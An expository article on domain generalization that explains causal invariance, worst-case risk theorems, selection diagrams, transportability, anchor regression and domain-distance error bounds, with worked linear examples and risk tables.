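# Domain generalization with invariant causal features: what the error bounds guarantee and where they stop

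## What is domain generalization, and why might causes help?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a predictor on data from several related settings so that it works in a new setting that supplied no data. For example, a group of hospitals might pool their records to train a diagnostic model, then sell it to a hospital that contributed no records. An early paper, *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), relates the problem to transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from earlier tasks on a new one. Domain generalization is transfer learning without any information about the new task during training.

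A domain, which some papers call an "environment", is one joint distribution P(X, Y) of features X and a label Y, such as the distribution at one hospital or in one year. Source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is where the predictor is used. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) define the task as learning from samples of M source domains, no two with the same distribution, to find a function from features to labels that minimizes expected loss in a target domain that differs from all M. In their example, a model trains on sketches, cartoons and art paintings, and then has to classify photographs.

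In the related problem of domain adaptation, the learner also has some data from the target, which may be unlabelled or have a few labels. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) stress in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* that in domain generalization the learner has no access to or knowledge of the target, and that the aim is to handle many possible targets instead of one. If the buying hospital sends a thousand scans before training starts, the problem becomes domain adaptation.

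The risk of a predictor in a domain is its expected loss there. A good predictor can still have high risk in a domain that is hard for every model, such as a hospital with blurry scanners. Excess risk corrects for this by subtracting the lowest risk that any predictor in the class under consideration could reach in the same domain. We can't compute risk exactly because we don't know the distribution, so ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the sample instead. With several source domains, ERM pools the data, uses all the features, and ignores which domain each record came from.

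*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the standard result that, with high probability, the true risk exceeds the training error by at most a term that shrinks as the sample grows, provided the class of functions is not too rich. This guarantee applies only when past and future observations come from the same distribution. When the distribution changes, a vision system that has learned to associate cows with pasture may fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

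Domain generalization is hopeless without an assumption about what stays the same across domains. Suppose a predictor does well in every source domain, but the target domain has the same features with every yes-or-no label reversed. The predictor is now wrong almost everywhere, and nothing in the source data rules that target out. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts the methods into four families: those that align the features of the source domains, those that simulate the shift by holding out some source domains during training, those that diversify the data artificially, and those that constrain the solution in other ways. The causal approach starts from an assumption about how the data arose, namely that the processes by which causes produce effects are more stable than the resulting correlations.

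### What can change between domains

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be factored as either P(X)P(Y | X) or P(Y)P(X | Y) (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023). Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of weather stations, which are at different altitudes in Austria and Switzerland. The average temperature at a given altitude should be much the same in both countries, because the same physics produces it, so a model that predicts temperature from altitude in one country should also work in the other. However, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that a learner with finite data may prefer a simple function that fits well where the source has most of its points, and the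 target may have most of its points elsewhere. A straight line that fits well at Austrian altitudes could predict poorly at the highest Swiss altitudes, even though the true relation is the same.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed. Influenza produces the same symptoms in January as in July, but more patients have it in January. Suppose 80% of influenza patients run a fever and 10% of other patients do. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a fever has influenza with probability 0.30 if 5% of all patients have it, and 0.84 if 40% do. So label shift also changes P(Y | X), and a model that learned its probabilities in July will underestimate the probability of influenza in January.

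Third, the label's conditional distribution can change in a way that no such reweighting explains. A flat in the capital and one in a small town sell for different prices even when they have the same floor area, age and number of rooms. If the table has no column for location, P(price | features) differs between the two markets.

How common each kind of shift is depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) notes that in image data, mostly the features shift, because people label a given picture consistently. In tables, the label given the features often changes, because of missing variables and hidden common causes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, a study of 86,000 model configurations, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that this second kind of shift was the most common in five tabular datasets.

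The direction of causation helps predict the type of shift. If the features cause the label, P(Y | X) describes the process that produces the label, and Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues see no reason for that process to change just because its inputs do. A change in the inputs then gives covariate shift. With handwritten digits, the label causes the features, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. P(X | Y) now describes the process, and if people start to write more 7s, the result is label shift.

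### Causal models and the case for stable mechanisms

A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

V := f(parents of V, U)

The parents of V are its direct causes, and U stands for everything else that affects V. The sign := marks an assignment, which, unlike an ordinary equation, can't be reversed. For example, altitude affects temperature, but heating a weather station doesn't change its altitude. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect turns the model into a graph, which most of this work assumes has no loops. Below, "causal features" means the parents of the label.

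An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. In a standard example, which Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues repeat, the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate, so a model may well predict births from storks. If a government breeds more storks, it replaces the equation for storks. The equation for births does not contain storks, so the birth rate stays the same even though the model predicts an increase.

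The same scheme can describe differences between domains. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) defines the shift set of two domains as the variables whose function or noise distribution differs between them. A variable's distribution can change without the variable belonging to the shift set. If one country puts its stations higher up than another, it records lower temperatures, but only altitude is in the shift set, because the equation for temperature is the same in both countries.

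Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a reason to expect a small shift set, based on the principle of independent mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates each variable from its causes is a separate module, and changing one module leaves the rest intact. They add the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few modules. In the weather example, changing P(altitude) leaves P(temperature | altitude) unchanged. If the same joint distribution is factored against the causal direction, into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), both factors will in general change together. The argument rests on an assumption about how the world works, and data from the source domains cannot prove that the assumption holds in an unseen target domain.

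A set of features is invariant if the label has the same conditional distribution given those features in all the domains considered, and an invariant predictor is the best predictor that uses only such a set. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, assumes that no domain alters the label's own equation or its noise. The label's parents, meaning its direct causes, then form an invariant set, even if the domains change the parents themselves. There are usually other invariant sets too. A variable that the label does not influence, directly or indirectly, adds no information about the label once the parents are known, so the set stays invariant when that variable is added to the parents. Patel proves that if the domains differ enough to expose every parent and every descendant of the label, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants.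 The parents are then the smallest invariant set.

An invariant set can also include an effect of the label if that effect arises in the same way in every domain. Kostin and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, with two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. Two populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. The causes are an invariant set. If the other symptoms arise in the same way in both populations, the causes together with those symptoms are also an invariant set, and a more informative one. The altered symptoms are spurious features because they predict the label in the source through a relation that can change in the target.

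Some methods require only that the mean of the label given the features be the same in every domain. Patel points out that this is strictly weaker than requiring the whole conditional distribution to be the same. If one laboratory's measurements of the label are twice as noisy as another's, the conditional means can be equal even though the conditional distributions differ.

In the tabular evidence, the label's conditional distribution often changes, but this does not by itself count against invariance. A search for an invariant subset of features makes sense precisely when the full set is not invariant. If P(Y | all features) never changed, there would be little reason to leave any feature out. The evidence does count against invariance when the change comes from a cause that the table omits, as in the example of the flats. Dropping floor area or age does not bring back the missing location,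 and there may be no invariant subset to find.

### Three properties that share a name

Papers use the word "invariance" for at least three different properties. They usually state them for a representation φ(X), meaning any function of the features, such as the output of a middle layer in a neural network. A method may require that one of the following be the same in every domain:

- P(Y | φ(X)), the distribution of the label given the representation. This is the property that defines an invariant set.
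- P(φ(X)), the distribution of the representation itself. A representation with this property is a matched representation.
- P(φ(X) | Y), the distribution of the representation given the label.

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, show that these requirements often contradict one another and that which one is sensible depends on the problem's causal structure. In their framework, an unseen factor affects the features but not the label. A hidden common cause links that factor to the label, and only the distribution of this common cause varies between domains. Exactly three families of causal graph fit this framework, and each supports a different one of the three requirements.

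The main example is a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and performed unevenly across 11 clinics in Thailand. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the photographs. Lighting does not cause the disease but could correlate with it, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see badly. Since the disease causes the damage seen in the photograph, the part of the image that lighting cannot affect has the same distribution given the label in every clinic.

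Matching the distribution of the representation across clinics would be a mistake here. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease in one clinic and 30% in another. A perfect detector flags 10% of patients in the first clinic and 30% in the second, so its output has a different distribution in each, and a method that requires a matched representation must rule it out. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong property may even increase a model's dependence on the spurious factors.

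A matched representation suits a different problem, such as predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat reviewers may get more favourable judgements, and the strength of that link may differ between books and electronics, but the part of the text unrelated to the writer's mood has the same distribution for both. Predicting a disease from many medical tests is different again because some tests reflect causes of the disease, others reflect its effects, and patient demographics confound all of them in ways that vary by hospital. The stable quantity there is the distribution of the label given its causal parents.

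The best predictor on the invariant part of the data minimizes risk in every domain only in the medical-test structure. In the eye clinics, a change in how common the disease is can still make the predictions worse, though only slightly if prevalence changes little. For the reviews, Wang and Veitch can offer no guarantee without further assumptions. Their analysis also shows a limit to the advice to use causal features. No pixel of a retinal photograph causes the disease, so the label has no causal parents among the features, and a predictor restricted to those parents would have no inputs.

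*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) considers domains that each add their own random offset to the label. The label then depends on the domain even given the representation, so a method that requires strict invariance imposes a condition the data cannot satisfy. The paper concludes that invariance and robustness are not the same in general.

### Four features, worked through

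Kostin and colleagues turn the skin-cancer sketch into a small linear model in which one can calculate every risk by hand. Two features cause the label and two are effects of it:

X1 = U1 + m1

X2 = U2 + m2

Y = X1 + X2 + U_Y

X3 = Y + U3 + m3

X4 = Y + U4 + m4

The five noise terms U are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Kostin and colleagues make them uniform, but for linear predictors only the variance matters. Domains can differ only in the four constants m, which are all zero in the source. In the target, m1, m2 and m3 equal t and m4 remains zero, so the shift set is {X1, X2, X3}. The loss is the squared error, and the predictors are linear functions with an intercept, fitted on unlimited source data.

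The best predictor of Y from its parents, X1 and X2, is their sum. Its error is U_Y, which has variance one, so the risk is 1. X1 and X2 are larger in the target, but Y rises with them by exactly as much as the prediction does, so the risk is still 1 for any t.

Now suppose we also use X4 to predict Y. Subtracting X1 + X2 from X4 leaves U_Y + U4, where U_Y is the part of Y that its parents don't determine and U4 is noise. Both have variance 1, so the best linear estimate of U_Y is half this sum. The error becomes (U_Y − U4)/2, with variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The way Y produces X4 doesn't change in the target, so the risk there is also 1/2, again for any t.

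Including X3 gives two noisy readings of U_Y, and the best estimate is a third of their sum. In the source, the error is (U_Y − U3 − U4)/3, with variance 3/9 = 1/3, the lowest any linear predictor can achieve. In the target, X3 includes an extra t that carries no information about Y, and the predictor adds a third of it to its estimate. The error becomes (U_Y − U3 − U4 − t)/3, and the risk is 1/3 + t²/9.

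The same model distinguishes the three properties called invariance. First, the distribution of Y given X1 and X2 is the same in both domains. Second, the difference X1 − X2 has the same distribution in both domains because the two shifts cancel. It doesn't help predict Y, though, so the best prediction from it is a constant, the source mean of Y. Since Y has variance 3 and its mean rises by 2t, the target risk is 3 + 4t². Third, the distribution of X4 given Y is the same in both domains. The best source predictor from X4 alone is 3/4 of X4, which has target error Y/4 − 3U4/4 and risk 3/4 + t²/4. This risk still grows with t because the distribution of Y changes between domains.

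| What the predictor uses | Target risk | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 (the parents) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| X4 alone | 3/4 + t²/4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| X1 − X2 | 3 + 4t² | 3.00 | 7.00 | 19.00 |

Ordinary training picks the predictor that uses all four features, which is the better choice for modest shifts. Its risk is 1/3 + t²/9, while the best invariant predictor has a risk of 1/2, so it does better as long as t is below √(3/2), about 1.22. That shift is somewhat larger than the standard deviation of the noise terms, which is 1. The predictor with all four features also does better than the one that uses only the parents until t reaches √6, about 2.45.

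Excess risk is a predictor's risk minus that of the best linear predictor fitted to the target itself, which would adjust its intercept for the shift and have a risk of 1/3 whatever t is. The predictor with X1, X2 and X4 therefore has an excess risk of 1/6 in every such target, even one identical to the source, because it discards the information in X3. The predictor with the parents alone has an excess risk of 2/3. Ordinary training has an excess risk of t²/9, which is zero when t = 0 and grows without limit as the shift gets larger.

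Which predictor to prefer depends on t, and in domain generalization the target is unseen. A few labelled target examples could help to choose between the candidates, and Kostin and colleagues prove how many are needed. Without them, the argument for the invariant predictor has to rest on the worst target under consideration, where it is provably the best choice under suitable conditions.

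## When does an invariant predictor keep its guarantee in an unseen domain?

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove that an invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk if the range of possible target domains is wide enough. Worst-case risk is a predictor's risk in the target domain where it does worst.

### The worst-case theorem

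Split the features into a set X_S that is invariant across the sources and the rest, X_N. Let 𝒫 contain every target in which the label has the same conditional distribution given X_S as in the sources. Apart from a technical condition on densities, nothing else about a target in 𝒫 has to match the sources. The invariant predictor is the conditional mean:

f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

According to the theorem, no continuous function f of all the features has a lower worst-case risk over 𝒫 than f_S, where the risk is the expected squared error E[(Y − f(X))²].

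To prove it, take any rival f and any target Q in 𝒫, with density q. Now construct another target P with density

p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N)

P has the same joint distribution of X_S and Y as Q, so it also belongs to 𝒫. The only difference is that in P the remaining features X_N are independent of everything else and carry no information about the label. Fix X_N at some value. The rival f is then a function of X_S alone, and no function of X_S has a lower squared error than the conditional mean f_S. This holds for every value of X_N, so it also holds on average. Since f_S ignores X_N, its risk is the same in P as in Q. Therefore

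risk of f in P ≥ risk of f_S in P = risk of f_S in Q

For every target Q, there is a target in which the rival does at least as badly as f_S does in Q, so the rival's worst case can't be better than that of f_S.

In the four-feature example, ordinary training gives the predictor (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3, which has a risk of 1/3 in the source. Suppose X_S consists of the parents, X1 and X2. In one such target, X3 and X4 keep their joint source distribution but are independent of the other variables. The ordinary predictor's risk rises to 31/9, about 3.4, while the predictor that uses only the parents still has a risk of 1.

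### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem ranks predictors but does not quantify their risk. In a given target domain, the risk of f_S is the average variance of the label given X_S. If the label is a linear function of X_S plus noise with the same distribution everywhere, this risk equals the variance of the noise. If the noise is larger for some values of X_S, a target may consist mostly of those values, which raises the risk. The set X_S may also be empty. The invariant predictor is then a constant, the mean of the label, and it is optimal under the theorem if that mean is stable across domains.

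The guarantee also depends on 𝒫 containing every distribution with the right conditional. The proof uses a target where symptoms are unrelated to the disease, and in many applications nobody expects such a target. With fewer possible targets, f_S may no longer have the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose that in the four-feature example, a single number t shifts X1, X2 and X3 together. The effects of the three shifts on the error of the predictor (X1 + X2 + X3)/4 + 3X4/8 then cancel. Its risk is 3/8 for every t, whereas the best predictor from an invariant set has a risk of 1/2. However, it fails if X3 shifts without the other two.

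A worst-case result also guarantees nothing about a typical target, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a second theorem about average risk. In their model, one extra feature is an effect of the label, Z = γY + noise, and each domain draws its own coefficient γ at random. If γ has mean zero, the invariant predictor's expected risk in a new domain is no higher than that of the pooled regression that includes Z. If the mean isn't zero, this holds only when γ varies enough between domains. If γ is instead nearly constant, Z is useful and leaving it out increases the expected risk.

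Finally, the theorem assumes that X_S stays invariant in the target domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that any nontrivial result on domain generalization can avoid such an untestable assumption.

### Parents only, or a larger set?

The theorem applies to any invariant set, so it doesn't determine which one to use. The four-feature example has two such sets, the parents {X1, X2} and the larger set {X1, X2, X4}, whose predictors have risks of 1 and 1/2, respectively. But if X4 shifts by s, the risk with the larger set becomes 1/2 + s²/4, so the parents give lower risk once s exceeds √2 (about 1.4).

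*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) calls the larger kind of set the "stable blanket", by analogy with the Markov blanket. When there are no hidden common causes, the Markov blanket of the label consists of its parents, its direct effects, and the other parents of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable adds information about the label. The stable blanket excludes every direct effect of the label whose mechanism shifts, along with everything downstream of that effect. It is the smallest set of the remaining features that makes the other remaining features redundant. In the example, the Markov blanket is all four features and the stable blanket is {X1, X2, X4}.

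An invariant predictor can use the label's causal parents even when they shift, and has to exclude only those effects of the label that shift. The stable blanket is therefore the natural choice for someone who knows which effects shift. The parents are the safer choice for someone who knows only that the label's own mechanism stays the same.

An invariant predictor can keep its guarantee in an unseen domain and still have a much higher error there than another predictor. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a case with ten binary causes. The label is 1 when an odd number of the causes are present, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. A feature W indicates the flips almost perfectly in the source domains but is a coin toss in the target. Another feature, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and copies W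 otherwise. A classifier that uses the causes and W errs in at most 4% of source cases but 49% of target cases. The causes alone give an error of 20% in every domain. Z alone gives an error of 4% in the target, although it is an effect of the label.

### Testing invariance with a selection diagram

Whether a set is invariant can be worked out from a causal graph and the shift set. Add a selection node D to the graph, with an arrow from D to every variable in the shift set. The result is a selection diagram. In the four-feature example, D points to X1, X2 and X3, and there are three paths from D to the label:

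D → X1 → Y

D → X2 → Y

D → X3 ← Y

A set of features passes the test if it blocks every path from D to Y, a condition known as d-separation. The label then has the same conditional distribution given that set in both domains. Two rules decide whether a path is blocked:

- If an arrow passes through a variable, or two arrows leave it, including the variable in the set blocks the path.
- If two arrows meet at a variable, as they do at X3, the path is blocked by default. Including that variable, or anything downstream of it, opens the path.

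The rule about meeting arrows is less intuitive. Suppose a symptom can be recorded as severe either because the patient is very ill or because the hospital tends to rate symptoms as more severe. Illness and rating habits may be unrelated, but among patients with the same recorded severity, those at hospitals that give higher ratings tend to be less ill. So once we know the recorded severity, knowing the hospital helps us predict how ill the patient is.

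Any set that omits either parent, X1 or X2, fails the test because the path through that parent stays open. The set {X1, X2} passes because it blocks both of these paths, and the path through X3 stays blocked when X3 is not in the set. {X1, X2, X4} also passes, since X4 isn't on any of the paths or downstream of X3. Adding X3 to either set opens the third path, so the resulting set fails. Of the 16 possible sets, only {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} pass, and they are the ones whose predictors had the same risk for every t.

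The test relies on the graph being right. A failed test also doesn't prove that the conditional distribution changes, since two shifts may happen to cancel.

### Combining several source domains

A selection diagram can also justify predictions that no single invariant set supports. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, call a representation φ(X) transportable if the source distributions and the diagram together determine the target's E[Y | φ(X)], even if it differs in the sources.

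For instance, suppose one hospital shares all the target's mechanisms except the one for X3. Another hospital shares the mechanism for X3 but not the one for the label. In neither hospital does the label have the target's conditional distribution given all four features. But the target's distribution follows from Bayes' rule, with P1 and P2 for the two hospitals:

P(y | x1, x2, x3, x4) ∝ P1(y | x1, x2) · P1(x4 | y) · P2(x3 | y)

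In the linear example, the second hospital's data show the shift t in X3, so the predictor can subtract it and use every feature. The risk falls to 1/3, the lowest that any linear predictor can reach in the target domain.

Conversely, a representation may fail to be transportable even when the distribution of the label given all the features never changes. Suppose a disease has two possible risk factors. With only factor A, 10% of people fall ill, and with only factor B, 60% do. If a model's only input is the number of risk factors, that input doesn't determine the probability of illness for someone with one factor. In the target domain, the probability could be anything between 10% and 60%, depending on how common each factor is there. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove this for sums of binary features in general.

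In a comparison of three methods on synthetic data with two sources, ordinary training did only slightly better than random guessing, and more data didn't help. The best invariant representation did better. The method that combined pieces from both sources did much better than the other two methods as the sample size grew, but it needed the true selection diagram.

When no diagram is available, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim instead assume that any mechanism that is the same in all the sources is also the same in the target, and that invariance across the sources is never a numerical coincidence. Under these assumptions, a representation is transportable exactly when it is invariant across the sources, so the guarantee depends on a condition that can be tested with source data.

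The guarantee depends mostly on the first of these assumptions, that a relationship that stays the same across the sources also holds in the target. In the paper's example, the sources are photographs of cats and dogs taken in the same room in spring and summer, and the target is the same room in autumn. If people switched on the lamp according to the same rule in spring and summer, the assumption is that they follow it in autumn too. This is plausible for one room, but harder to defend when the sources are data on the economies of the United States and China and the target is India.

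### Bounding the risk when the target is not determined

The sources and the diagram are often consistent with several target distributions. In that case, Jalaldoust and colleagues look for the highest risk a given predictor could have across them, a problem they call partial transportability. Their method searches over all structural causal models that reproduce the source data and respect the diagram.

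For discrete variables, a finite search is enough to find the worst-case risk. If a binary label has one binary parent X, each individual follows one of four rules, whatever the hidden details: always 0, always 1, copy X, or do the opposite of X. A model therefore reduces to a probability distribution over these rules and the values of X. The requirements that models match the source data and that domains share mechanisms become equations in these probabilities, and the worst-case risk is the highest risk among the distributions that satisfy them. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this bound is tight, meaning that some permitted target attains it.

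In one example, a hidden variable affects both X and the label. The rule "predict the opposite of X" errs in about 11% of cases in one source domain and 6% in the other. The target domain shares the label's mechanism with one source and the feature's mechanism with the other. The rule's worst-case error in the target is 18%, which is higher than in either source but low enough to be useful, and no other classifier has a lower worst-case error.

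For larger problems, neural networks replace the exact search, and training alternates between finding the worst target for a classifier and retraining the classifier on it. On images of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in the source domains, ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95%. A method that searches for an invariant representation had 65%, and the alternating procedure had 25%, the lowest possible. The comparison is uneven because only the alternating procedure had the diagram.

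The neural search can also miss the worst target. In the example with ten causes, it found a worst-case error of about 5% for the classifier that uses Z. But Z copies W a tenth of the time, and the stated assumptions seem to allow a target where W always disagrees with the label, which would raise the error to 10%. That is still half the causal predictor's error, but it is twice what the search found, which is a problem for a safety guarantee.

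### When the label's own mechanism shifts

So far, we have assumed that the label depends on its parents in the same way in every domain. If this mechanism changes between domains, the selection diagram contains the direct arrow D → Y, which no set of features can block.

Suppose a constant c is added to the label's equation in the four-feature example, with no other shift. The risk is 1 + c² with the parents alone, 1/2 + c²/4 with the parents and X4, and 1/3 + c²/9 with all four features. The risk of the causal predictor, which uses only the parents, rises most because the shift doesn't affect them. The shift does change the features that the label causes, so a predictor that uses those features partly adjusts for it.

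Du and Xiang (2022), in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, turn this observation into a method. In their introductory example, the weight a of one parent differs between domains:

Y = a·X1 + X2 + noise

X3 = Y + X1 + noise

With standard normal noise, the best prediction of Y in a domain is (a − 1)X1/2 + X2/2 + X3/2, which is no use in a new domain where a is unknown. However, the best prediction of X3 from X1 and X2, call it M, is (1 + a)X1 + X2, and it also depends on a. Substituting it removes a from the formula:

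prediction of Y = M/2 − X1 + X3/2

These coefficients are the same in every domain. M depends only on the features, so it can be estimated in the target domain without labels. The method requires the label to have at least one effect among the features. It also requires unlabelled target data, which makes the problem domain adaptation. The method covers changes in the weights of the parents but not arbitrary changes in the label's noise.

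### When there are hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can break the guarantee even if the label's mechanism never changes. Suppose a hidden variable H affects both X1 and the label, and X1 is in the shift set. This creates the path D → X1 ← H → Y. Including X1 opens this path, but excluding it leaves D → X1 → Y open, so no set of features passes the test, not even the set of parents.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, show what survives. They write the label as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ collects the noise and the influence of H. With hidden causes, f is generally not the conditional mean of the label given the features. For any other predictor g, the risk in a target is

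E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

The causal function f has risk Var(ξ) in every target, as long as only the features' mechanisms change. If the features are independent of H in at least one possible target, as they would be if someone set them at random, then the last term is zero in that target and g has a risk of at least Var(ξ) there. In that case, f has the lowest worst-case risk.

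Without such a target, g may do better by using the features to infer H. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if a predictor has a lower worst-case risk than f, the mean squared difference between the two is at most 4Var(ξ) in any target. They also show that a predictor tuned to improve on f over one set of targets can do worse than f if the true target lies outside that set.

All this assumes that H has the same distribution in every domain. If H shifts, the causal function's risk is no longer constant either, because ξ contains H.

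### When the target lies outside the source data

Even a perfectly invariant relation is of little use where there are no data to learn it from. The support of the features is, roughly, the region where they can occur. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the target's support lies inside the sources' support, and the shifts in the features are suitably restricted, knowing the causal function on the source support is enough to generalize. If the target's support extends further and the causal function could be any continuous function, generalization is impossible. For any predictor, there is then a model that fits the source distribution exactly but in which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best attainable by an arbitrarily large amount.

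The worst-case theorem also has this problem. It shows that E[Y | X_S] is the best predictor, but this function can only be learned from the sources where they have data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid the problem in their main results by assuming that the function is linear, so its values on the source support determine it everywhere.

A weaker assumption is that the function's slope never exceeds some K. Two such functions that agree on the source support can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. If every possible target makes the features independent of the hidden causes, Christiansen and colleagues show that the worst-case risk exceeds the best attainable by at most

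4δ²K²

For the weather stations in the first section, suppose temperature changes by at most 10 °C per kilometre of altitude and some target stations are half a kilometre higher than any source station. The bound is then 4 × 0.25 × 100 = 100 squared degrees, which corresponds to an error of 10 °C. At 50 metres above the highest source station, it corresponds to 1 °C. The guarantee is useful near the source data but soon becomes too weak to be useful farther away.

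### Anchor regression: protection against shifts of bounded size

Ordinary training suits data with no new shift, while the causal function suits shifts of any size. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) offers a compromise between these extremes for linear models. The method uses an anchor A, a variable that accounts for differences within the training data and that no other variable in the model influences. A can be a label for the domain each record came from.

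For a coefficient vector b, let R = Y − Xb be the prediction error, and let R_A be the part of R that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

E[(R − R_A)²] + γE[R_A²]

If the anchor is the domain, R_A is the average error in each domain, so a large γ penalizes predictors that systematically predict too high in one domain and too low in another. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, it approaches instrumental variables, a standard method for estimating causal effects. Instrumental variables recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the label only through the features.

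Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case risk over a specific set of shifts. With a single anchor variable, the set consists of shifts in the same direction as those the anchor produced in training, up to √γ times their typical size. The size of the penalty therefore determines how large a shift the objective protects against.

In their example, H is hidden, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise terms have variance one:

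X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The causal coefficient is 1, and ordinary least squares gives 5/3 because X is also a clue to H. Anchor regression gives (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), or about 1.29 for γ = 5. In the target, a fixed shift t replaces A, which leads to these risks:

| Method | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 10.33 |
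| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 5.33 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case risk for shifts up to √5 (about 2.2) and does better than the causal coefficient until t reaches about 3.5. If H shifts instead of X, the causal coefficient is the worst of the three at every shift size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same ordering in a similar example. Their theorem allows the anchor to act on hidden variables or on the label itself, so it can cover shifts that break the causal guarantee if the training data contain shifts of the same kind.

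The same reasoning improves on the stable blanket in the four-feature example. Suppose X1 and X2 may shift by any amount, but X3 by no more than τ. The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case risk keeps X3 with a reduced weight of 1/(3 + 2τ²), and its worst-case risk is (1 + τ²)/(3 + 2τ²). This risk is 1/3 when τ = 0, 0.45 when τ = 2, and approaches 1/2, the risk of the stable blanket, as τ grows. The predictor designed for τ = 2 still does better than the stable blanket until the true shift reaches about 3.1.

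The user has to choose γ without seeing the target, and the guarantee doesn't cover shifts in directions that the anchor never produced in training. The guarantee is also hard to extend beyond linear models. Christiansen and colleagues consider a case with hidden common causes where the label depends linearly on the features, but the features may depend on the anchor through any continuous function. If the anchor can take values outside its training range, every predictor except the causal function can have arbitrarily large error.

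## How do bounds based on the distance between domains work, and where do they fail?

While the worst-case theorem only ranks predictors, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target risk of any predictor, causal or not. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the probability that a yes-or-no predictor h errs in the source and in the target. Then

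ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

where d(S, T) is a distance between the two feature distributions and λ is the ideal joint error.

### A bound from the triangle inequality

The last two terms depend on the class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Any two predictors in the class disagree with each other at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½d(S, T), half the distance between the domains. The ideal joint error is the lowest sum of source and target risk that a single predictor in the class can reach.

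This distance ignores differences that don't matter to the class of predictors. If every predictor in it uses only a patient's age, two hospitals whose patients differ only in height are at distance zero. An earlier bound in the same paper uses total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Ben-David and colleagues object that total variation counts irrelevant differences and that nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample. The earlier bound also uses the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules instead of λ. This difference is zero if the label has the same distribution given the features in both domains.

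The proof takes four lines. Let h* be the predictor that attains λ, and let dis_S(h, h*) be the probability that h and h* disagree in the source. If h gets an example wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or h and h* disagree on it. This is the triangle inequality for classification error, and it gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*)

≤ ε_T(h*) + dis_S(h, h*) + ½d(S, T)

≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½d(S, T)

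= ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The second line uses the definition of the distance, and the third uses the triangle inequality again, this time in the source.

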